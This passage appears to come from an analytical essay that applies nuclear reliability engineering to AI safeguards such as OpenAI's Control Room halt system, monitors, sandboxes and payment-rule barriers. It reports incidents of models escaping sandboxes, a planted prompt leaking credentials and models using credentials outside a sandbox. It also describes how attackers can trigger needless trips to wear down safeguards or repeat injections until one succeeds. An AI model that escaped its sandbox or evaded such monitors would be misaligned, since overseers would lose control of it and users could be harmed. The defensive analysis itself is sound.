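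If Control Room fails, the engines reject all requests, much as Sizewell B's Laddics go into a safe state when they lose power. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reported that this already applied to research on the most advanced models and would extend to the rest within days. OpenAI has separate ways to take down the models it offers to the public.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that a halt can take up to 35 seconds because the system handles the volume of requests by using a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against this kind of shortcut. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

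The monitor that orders a halt is usually another model, so Control Room has the same weakness as any fixed rule that relies on a learned detector. A halt also stops only the model's output. The job's code keeps running, much as a tripped reactor keeps giving off heat. If the model had already started a program to upload files, that program would presumably continue until it finished or someone closed the sandbox.

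### Detecting, deciding and stopping

The time that matters is the total:

delay = time to detect + time to decide + time to halt

In the September incident, OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically, but it didn't. According to Diario TI, there was confusion over whether to stop the run, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. At Salem, where the automatic trip also failed, operators took 25 seconds to shut the reactor down by hand on the second occasion.

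OpenAI already had a rule for such cases. In August, it had set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. Staff then had 30 minutes to establish that the alert was false, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they were to pause the run immediately if they could not. This default is sensible because indecision leads to a pause. If staff had followed it in September, the run would have stopped about two hours earlier. Even when staff meet these targets, the process can take an hour, and Control Room's 35 seconds are only about 1% of that.

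Whether an hour is fast enough depends on the harm. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from their sandboxes more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring, which would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A halt within the next half hour would have prevented the break-in with more than a day to spare. The replay is a favourable test, though, because OpenAI had expanded the monitoring after that incident.

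Other harms are much faster. Stealing a one-terabyte model over a ten-gigabit connection would take 13 minutes. If a halt ordered at the very start cut the connection 35 seconds later, about 44 gigabytes, or 4% of the model, would already have left. In Anthropic's exercise with the planted prompt, a single request sent out an employee's credentials, so no later halt could have stopped the leak.

The number of agents matters too. If one job runs 1,000 copies of an agent at once (an invented number), they have nearly ten hours of combined working time in 35 seconds.

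After stopping the September run, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October, 11 days after the incident. OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. According to NDTV Profit, the repairs included a second layer of network blocking and a list of approved sites. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, states that the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

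Training runs are relatively easy to trip. Developers save the model's weights at intervals, so they can resume from the last saved copy, and few people outside the company depend on the run. An 11-day pause would be more disruptive in a service that customers use every hour.

### The cost of needless trips

Claude Code's permission requests are the best evidence on how frequent interruptions affect people. Each request was a small trip, because the agent had to wait for an answer. Users approved about 93% of the requests. Within weeks, Anthropic noticed "approval fatigue", in which users paid less attention to each request as more came in.

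Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not by itself show that users were careless. But a user who approved 93% of requests at random would stop only 7% of the harmful ones. Experienced users let the agent proceed automatically about twice as often as new users did, and also interrupted it more often. They had largely stopped checking each step and instead intervened when the agent seemed to go wrong, which works only if they notice in time.

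Simple arithmetic explains the fatigue. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a barrier stops 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 actions, it will stop about 100 harmless ones and, on average, 0.9 harmful ones. A clerk who overrides every stop without looking will be right more than 99% of the time. If the barrier stopped only 0.1% of harmless actions, about one stop in twelve would be justified, and the clerk would have much more reason to look.

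Anthropic's process sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, so a programmer who used to see 50 a day would see about eight. Most steps no longer needed a decision because the sandbox limited what the agent could reach. Simply asking less often would also have reduced the prompts, but it would have let more harmful actions through. The automatic mode that Anthropic added later has this drawback, because its classifiers catch only about 83% of the actions in which an agent oversteps its task.

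Larger trips cause more expense and delay. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold afterwards, and many other jobs had to wait until staff could move them to more secure computers. According to Help Net Security, the stricter requirements caused significant costs and delays, and the expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. This pause and the one in September were both needed, since models had escaped. But a needless pause of the same length would cause about as much expense and delay, which may partly explain why staff hesitated in September.

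People whose work a barrier interrupts tend to weaken it. They see every interruption but usually can't see the harm the barrier prevents. They may also be able to change its settings. For example, a company whose agent leaves most of its banking tasks unfinished under CaMeL will be tempted to switch off the policies that block them. This pressure does not always lead to a bad decision. When Anthropic moved Cowork's main program out of the unreliable virtual machine, it kept the agent's code inside, whereas a customer in a hurry might have turned off the virtual machine altogether.

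Control Room could come under the same pressure. The engines refuse all requests when it is down, so every breakdown is a needless trip that stops all the research Control Room covers. If that happened often, researchers would have a strong reason to run models outside it.

Attackers can also cause needless trips. A fraudster could send the company dozens of harmless invoices full of suspicious phrases, so that the classifier stops the agent each time. After a week of late payments and complaints from suppliers, the clerk might raise the classifier's threshold or start approving everything it stops. The fraudster could then send a fraudulent invoice.

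## How much risk reduction a second barrier can claim

Suppose the company's classifier misses one fraudulent invoice in a hundred, and its payment rules miss one in ten. If the two fail independently, only one fraudulent invoice in a thousand gets past both. But separate systems rarely fail independently, even when different people build them. Reliability engineers have worked out how much risk reduction they can claim instead when a complex system has a very simple backup. Their result also applies to AI barriers, but it needs adjusting for dangers that a barrier cannot detect and for opponents who keep trying to get past it.

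### Separate programs, shared mistakes

Knight and Leveson reported the classic test of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. In their experiment, 27 students at two American universities separately wrote the same program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

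Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. The programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one student tested for an angle of zero degrees but forgot that 180 degrees also gives a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought the students had misunderstood the geometry. They did not blame the specification, which they had cleaned up after an earlier experiment.

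Programs written by AI agents also fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated this experiment with 48 such programs. Two or more failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Combining the programs still reduced failures. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a majority vote among three failed 131 times, and about two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed.

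Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit on a wider range of problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved without error from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the expected gain.

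### Why difficult demands matter

In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee proposed an explanation for such results. Some demands are difficult for almost any system, so if one safeguard misses an invoice, the invoice is probably a difficult one and the other safeguard is more likely to miss it too. Ghanem gives the formula

P(both miss) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where b and t are the chances that the first and second safeguards miss a particular demand, and E[b] and E[t] are the averages over all demands. Multiplying the averages gives the right answer only if the covariance, Cov(b, t), is zero. It is positive if the same demands tend to be difficult for both safeguards.

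Suppose a classifier misses 50% of an especially deceptive tenth of attacks and 1% of the rest (these numbers are invented). It then misses 5.9% of attacks overall. The company could add any of four safeguards as a second barrier.

| Second safeguard | Attacks it misses | Attacks that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| Fails independently of the classifier | 5.9% | 0.35% |
| Has trouble with the same tenth of attacks | 5.9% | 2.5% |
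| Has trouble with a different tenth | 5.9% | 0.11% |
| Cruder, but fails independently | 30% | 1.8% |

A second classifier with the same weakness lets through seven times as many attacks as you would expect from multiplying the two failure rates. The third safeguard does better than an independent one because it stops the attacks the classifier tends to miss. Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989 that this is possible in principle if designers deliberately use methods with different weaknesses, which they called forced diversity. Their theory supports pairing a classifier with a rule that works in a completely different way, but it does not predict how much any particular pair will benefit.

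The fourth safeguard misses five times as many attacks as the second classifier, yet it is the better addition. Similarly, in AI alignment research, Dung and Mai would often prioritize techniques whose failures have little in common with those of other techniques, even if the prioritized techniques fail more often.

Engineers sometimes know where one system is weak but have only an average failure rate for the other. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*, studied a reactor protection system with software in one channel and only hardware in the other. They could estimate how often the hardware would fail for each type of accident, but had only an overall figure for the software. They therefore assumed the worst case, in which the software's failures all occur in the types of accident where the hardware is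 most likely to fail.

For example, suppose the software fails on one demand in 1,000. The hardware fails on one in 1,000 ordinary demands, but on one in 100 demands of a harder type, which makes up a tenth of the total. Multiplying the average failure rates gives about two joint failures in a million demands. In the worst case, where all the software's failures fall on the harder type, there are ten. If the hardware were equally likely to fail on every type of demand, the two channels would fail independently, even if the software failed more often on some types than others.

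### Measuring shared errors

Ghanem proposes dividing the observed rate of joint failures by the rate expected if failures were independent. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and the second classifier in the table has a ratio of about 7. The ratio was about 10 for the student programs and nearly 4 for the AI-written ones, although those two figures count failures by any two or more programs, not by one particular pair.

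Language models also share errors when they answer questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. It scored each of the 703 pairs by how often both models gave the same wrong answer. A score of 0 means no more often than chance, and 1 is the maximum.

They then looked for a way to predict which pairs of models would share few errors. Their best measure was how well two models' answers to open-ended prompts compressed together, since answers with similar patterns compress well. The average score for shared errors was 0.167 among the pairs most alike by this measure and 0.086 among the least alike. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning made almost no difference. A developer who picked models by the compression measure might therefore halve their shared errors, but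 would not eliminate them. The benchmarks were mostly exam-style questions, so classifiers that look for attacks might give different figures.

Better models may not solve the problem. Ghanem cites work by Goel and colleagues, who found that as models become more capable, their errors become more alike.

Testing can measure how often two safeguards fail together only if joint failures are fairly common. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent in systems that must almost never fail. To be 95% confident that two safeguards fail together on fewer than one demand in a million, a company would need about three million random tests without a joint failure, and it would have to repeat the tests if it retrained the classifier.

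### A bound for a very simple backup

Littlewood ran into this problem in the early 1990s, when he helped assess Sizewell B. The plant's primary protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it had no faults. Instead, it was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system had no software and did much less, so engineers could plausibly claim that its design had no faults.

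Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, showed how to combine these two kinds of claim. They call the complex channel A and the simple one B. B is "perfect" if it would never fail in a way that matters, however long it ran. Let pA be the chance that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and pB the chance that B is imperfect. The argument then has four steps:

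1. The whole system fails only if A and B fail on the same demand.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The chance of system failure is then at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
4. B is either perfect or imperfect on every demand alike. Learning that it is imperfect therefore does not change the chance that A fails on the next one, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

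P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

If pA is one in 1,000 and pB is one in 100, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. Difficult demands do not invalidate this calculation, because pB is the probability that B's design contains a fault, not the rate at which B fails. A failure by B on one demand would suggest that the demand was difficult, and so that A was more likely to fail too, whereas knowing that B's design has a fault somewhere gives no information about how difficult the next demand will be. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out parts that break or wear out.

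Any particular backup either contains a fault or doesn't, so Littlewood and Rushby suggest treating pB, the probability that it does, as the share of faulty backups among all those the same development process might have produced. They considered values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for thoroughly verified software, but admitted that nobody had experience of estimating such numbers.

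If the final testing reveals a single relevant fault, B is imperfect and the developers have to replace it. The network filter in Cowork failed this standard because it let an attacker receive a user's documents. Three Claude Code vulnerabilities were also in software that Anthropic had written, so a pB of 0.1 may be optimistic for a new barrier built in-house. The hypervisors and other widely used components have held up, which supports a lower pB for them.

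### Doubts that affect both channels

Even this multiplication can go wrong in practice, because assessors do not know pA and pB exactly. If A fails a test because its designers misunderstood a requirement, an assessor should also become more doubtful about B. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into a separate term, C, and assume that if they are justified, the system will certainly fail:

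P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

For a well-designed system, they suggest a C of one in 100,000. With the values of pA and pB above, the bound is then about two in 100,000, half of it from C. Cutting pB a further hundredfold, to one in 10,000, would lower the bound only to about one in 100,000. British assessors often apply a similar limit to any single system, rejecting claimed failure probabilities below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, however good the evidence.

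For an invoice agent, C would cover a server that runs both safeguards, or a payment policy that the classifier's trainers and the rule's author both misunderstood. Shared dependencies like these have often caused trouble in AI systems, so one in 100,000 would be very hard to justify.

### "Quasi-perfect" backups

A backup that has passed a million tests may be perfect, or it may fail once in ten million demands, and testing alone can hardly distinguish the two. Zhao found in earlier work that, under the most cautious assumptions, even an endless series of successful tests would not increase an assessor's confidence that a backup was perfect.

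Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, therefore replaced perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure rate no higher than some tiny number ε. If pB now stands for the chance that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

The right ε depends on how many demands the backup will face. In the paper's example, a reactor channel faces two demands a year for 50 years. To have a 99% chance of meeting all 100, it needs an ε of about one in 10,000. If an invoice agent faced 10,000 attacks a year for five years (an invented figure), its barrier would need an ε of about one in five million for the same chance of stopping them all.

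With this definition, successful tests increase confidence, but it takes many of them. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, where ε is one in a million, the upper limit on pB fell only from 0.78 to 0.74 after 100,000 tests without a failure, but fell to 0.00014 after ten million. A computer can run a short payment rule ten million times quickly, but it is hard to choose tests that represent the demands the rule will face in use.

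### Adding coverage

A perfect backup does only what its designers specified. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005, although its other tanks held plenty of fuel. A control computer was sending the right commands to the fuel pumps, but a fault kept the commands from reaching them. A separate computer monitored the fuel levels. However, the plane's warning system suppressed that computer's low-fuel alarm unless both control computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby think the system should have monitored the distribution of fuel between the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

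For an AI barrier, the gap between doing its job and preventing the harm is often much wider. Coverage, written c, is the share of demands in which a barrier can detect the danger or limit the harm. Outside its coverage, the barrier contributes nothing and the system fails as often as A does. Inside, Littlewood and Rushby's bound applies. If A fails equally often inside and outside,

P(system fails) ≤ pA × [(1 − c) + c × pB]

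Suppose payment rules cover 70% of the attacks on the invoice agent and have a 10% chance of being imperfect. The factor in square brackets is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, so the rules remove at least 63% of the failures. Perfect rules would lower the factor only to 0.30. The table gives the factor for other values.

| Coverage | pB = 0.1 | pB = 0.01 | Perfect barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
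| 90% | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

At 70% coverage, the company would gain more from raising coverage to 80%, which gives a factor of 0.28, than from making the existing rules perfect. It might raise coverage by comparing each invoice with the delivery record. At 99% coverage, further checks on the rules themselves are much more worthwhile.

Nobody has measured coverage for a deployed agent, but tests give a rough idea. In Garby and colleagues' banking tests, a barrier that only enforced the plan would have covered 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, or about 67%. Real attackers might choose a very different mix.

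The assumption that A fails equally often inside and outside the barrier's coverage is also doubtful. A false total on an otherwise normal invoice may be hard for both the classifier and the payment rules to catch. If the classifier fails three times as often outside the rules' coverage as inside, the factor rises from 0.37 to 0.61. If it fails three times as often inside, the factor falls to 0.21. A company could find out which is closer to the truth by sorting the attacks its classifier has missed into those the rules cover and those they don't.

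### When both systems share a part

The Dutch study *The contribution to safety of a diverse backup system* (Postma and Brinkman, 2014) modelled a digital reactor protection system that failed on about 1.6 demands in 10,000 without a backup. A backup that ran all the time, with its own sensors, lowered that figure by 23%, while one that took over only when the main system had detected its own failure lowered it by 1%.

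The backup's benefit was limited mainly because it and the protection system sent their commands through the same priority modules, which put safety commands ahead of ordinary ones. Undetected faults common to those modules caused more than 60% of the failures, and no backup upstream of the modules could prevent those failures. When Postma and Brinkman assumed that the modules had no common faults, the continuous backup lowered the failure probability by 84%.

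The study is weaker evidence against backups that protect against software faults. It used failure rates for the computers from a handbook on electronic hardware and a generic percentage for common faults, so its model hardly includes the programming errors that worried Sizewell B's regulators. It also covered only one protective function.

Still, two of its results probably carry over to AI systems. If the classifier and the payment rules both depend on one proxy to block a payment, faults in the proxy limit how much further the rules can reduce risk. The rules should also check every payment, not only those for which the classifier reports an error, because a classifier that an attacker has fooled usually reports none.

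### An opponent who keeps trying

All these calculations treat demands as random, but a fraudster can choose them. In Anthropic's reported benchmark results for Claude Opus 4.7, the success rate of prompt injections rose from about 0.1% on a single attempt to 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts.

Persistence alone could explain that increase. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, at least one of 100 would succeed about 9.5% of the time. The measured figure is lower, perhaps because some targets resist every attempt or because Anthropic rounded the 0.1%. pA is about 55 times higher over 100 attempts than for a single attempt. With 70% coverage and a pB of 0.1, the bound rises from about one in 2,700 to about one in 50.

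Attackers can reuse a prompt that works. The planted prompt in Anthropic's exercise worked almost every time, so pA for that prompt was close to 1. As pA approaches 1, the bound inside the barrier's coverage becomes pB, and the learned safeguard adds almost no protection there.

For attacks that the second barrier is designed to cover, Littlewood and Rushby's bound holds up well against an attacker who tries repeatedly, because it already assumes that an imperfect second barrier fails whenever the first does. Suppose the second barrier has a 10% chance of containing a flaw. An attacker who tries 20 times has at most a 10% chance of getting through it, since there is a 90% chance that no flaw exists. If the barrier instead missed a random 10% of attacks, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 88% of the time.

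A quasi-perfect barrier offers less protection than a perfect one. A failure rate of one in a million is reassuring if demands are random, but an attacker who can study the barrier's code may find an input that defeats it.

Attackers can also choose their victims. If 50 companies each build their own barrier, and each barrier has a 10% chance of being flawed, about five will be flawed. A criminal who tests all 50 can concentrate on those five, so pB will be much higher than 0.1 among the companies that suffer serious attacks. If all 50 companies use the same product, either all of them have the flaw or none do.

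The attacker's best option may be to avoid the barrier. Someone who knows that the company pays only approved accounts can instead try a false total on an approved supplier's invoice. If every attacker did this, effective coverage would fall to zero and the barrier would not reduce the number of successful attacks. It could still reduce the harm, because a stranger gains nothing when the company overpays Harlow Paper. The attack is useful mainly to someone who works at Harlow Paper or controls its account.

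Sometimes a safeguard has to withstand the model itself. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that, in tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Claude Mythos 5.

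### What each kind of backup leaves out

Sizewell B's backup doesn't cover every event either. The events its safety case leaves out may include some very serious accidents, but they are rare by definition, so leaving them out adds little to the total risk.

An AI barrier does not cover harms that it cannot represent, because it cannot distinguish them from harmless actions. These harms are not necessarily rare or mild, and an opponent may deliberately make them common.

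Suppose that 90 of every 100 attacks on a company try to redirect a payment and would each cost £4,000. The other ten use false but plausible advice to persuade a manager to sign a bad contract, and would each cost £200,000. A perfect rule about bank accounts covers 90% of the attacks but only about 15% of the possible losses, because the redirected payments would cost £360,000 in total and the contracts £2 million. These numbers are invented, and the rule would cover a much larger share of the losses if the contracts cost less, but the example shows why a company should weight coverage by harm as well as count attacks.

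It is still uncertain whether the worst harms from AI fall outside what fixed barriers can cover. Bandwidth caps and air gaps can limit the theft of a powerful model's weights, which could be among the most serious harms. Fixed barriers do much less against a model that manipulates the people who oversee it or quietly does poor safety research. Those harms could also be very serious, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how often they will happen.

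### Proofs written by AI

Formal verification may make it easier to reduce the chance that a barrier is imperfect. In October 2026, Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs in them. A proof checker, an ordinary program that verifies each logical step, can confirm the proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* compares this work with seL4, an operating system kernel whose verification took 20 person-years.

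Such proofs could make a big difference to the kernels, filters and payment programs that barriers depend on, most of which are too large to test completely. Littlewood and Rushby considered proof one of the strongest kinds of evidence for perfection, because a proof covers all the cases it describes, including those no tester would think to try. It matters little if the prover is an AI model, or even the same model that the barrier restrains, as long as the checker is sound.

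How much risk a proof removes depends heavily on what it proves. One of the new results shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That rules out an important kind of fault, but the result does not cover larger inputs, programs with several threads or other kinds of mistakes. Ghanem points out that seL4's proof is also limited by its assumptions about the hardware, the compiler and the code that starts the system.

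If proofs lowered the payment rules' pB from 0.1 to 0.01, the factor at 70% coverage would improve only from 0.37 to about 0.31. The benefit is larger against an attacker who already has a prompt that fools the classifier. The chance that an attack covered by the rules gets through would then fall from at most one in ten to at most one in 100.

Proving that a safeguard correctly enforces its rule does not make the rule cover more cases. Cowork's original network filter correctly enforced an inadequate rule, so a proof that it worked as designed would not have prevented the leak.
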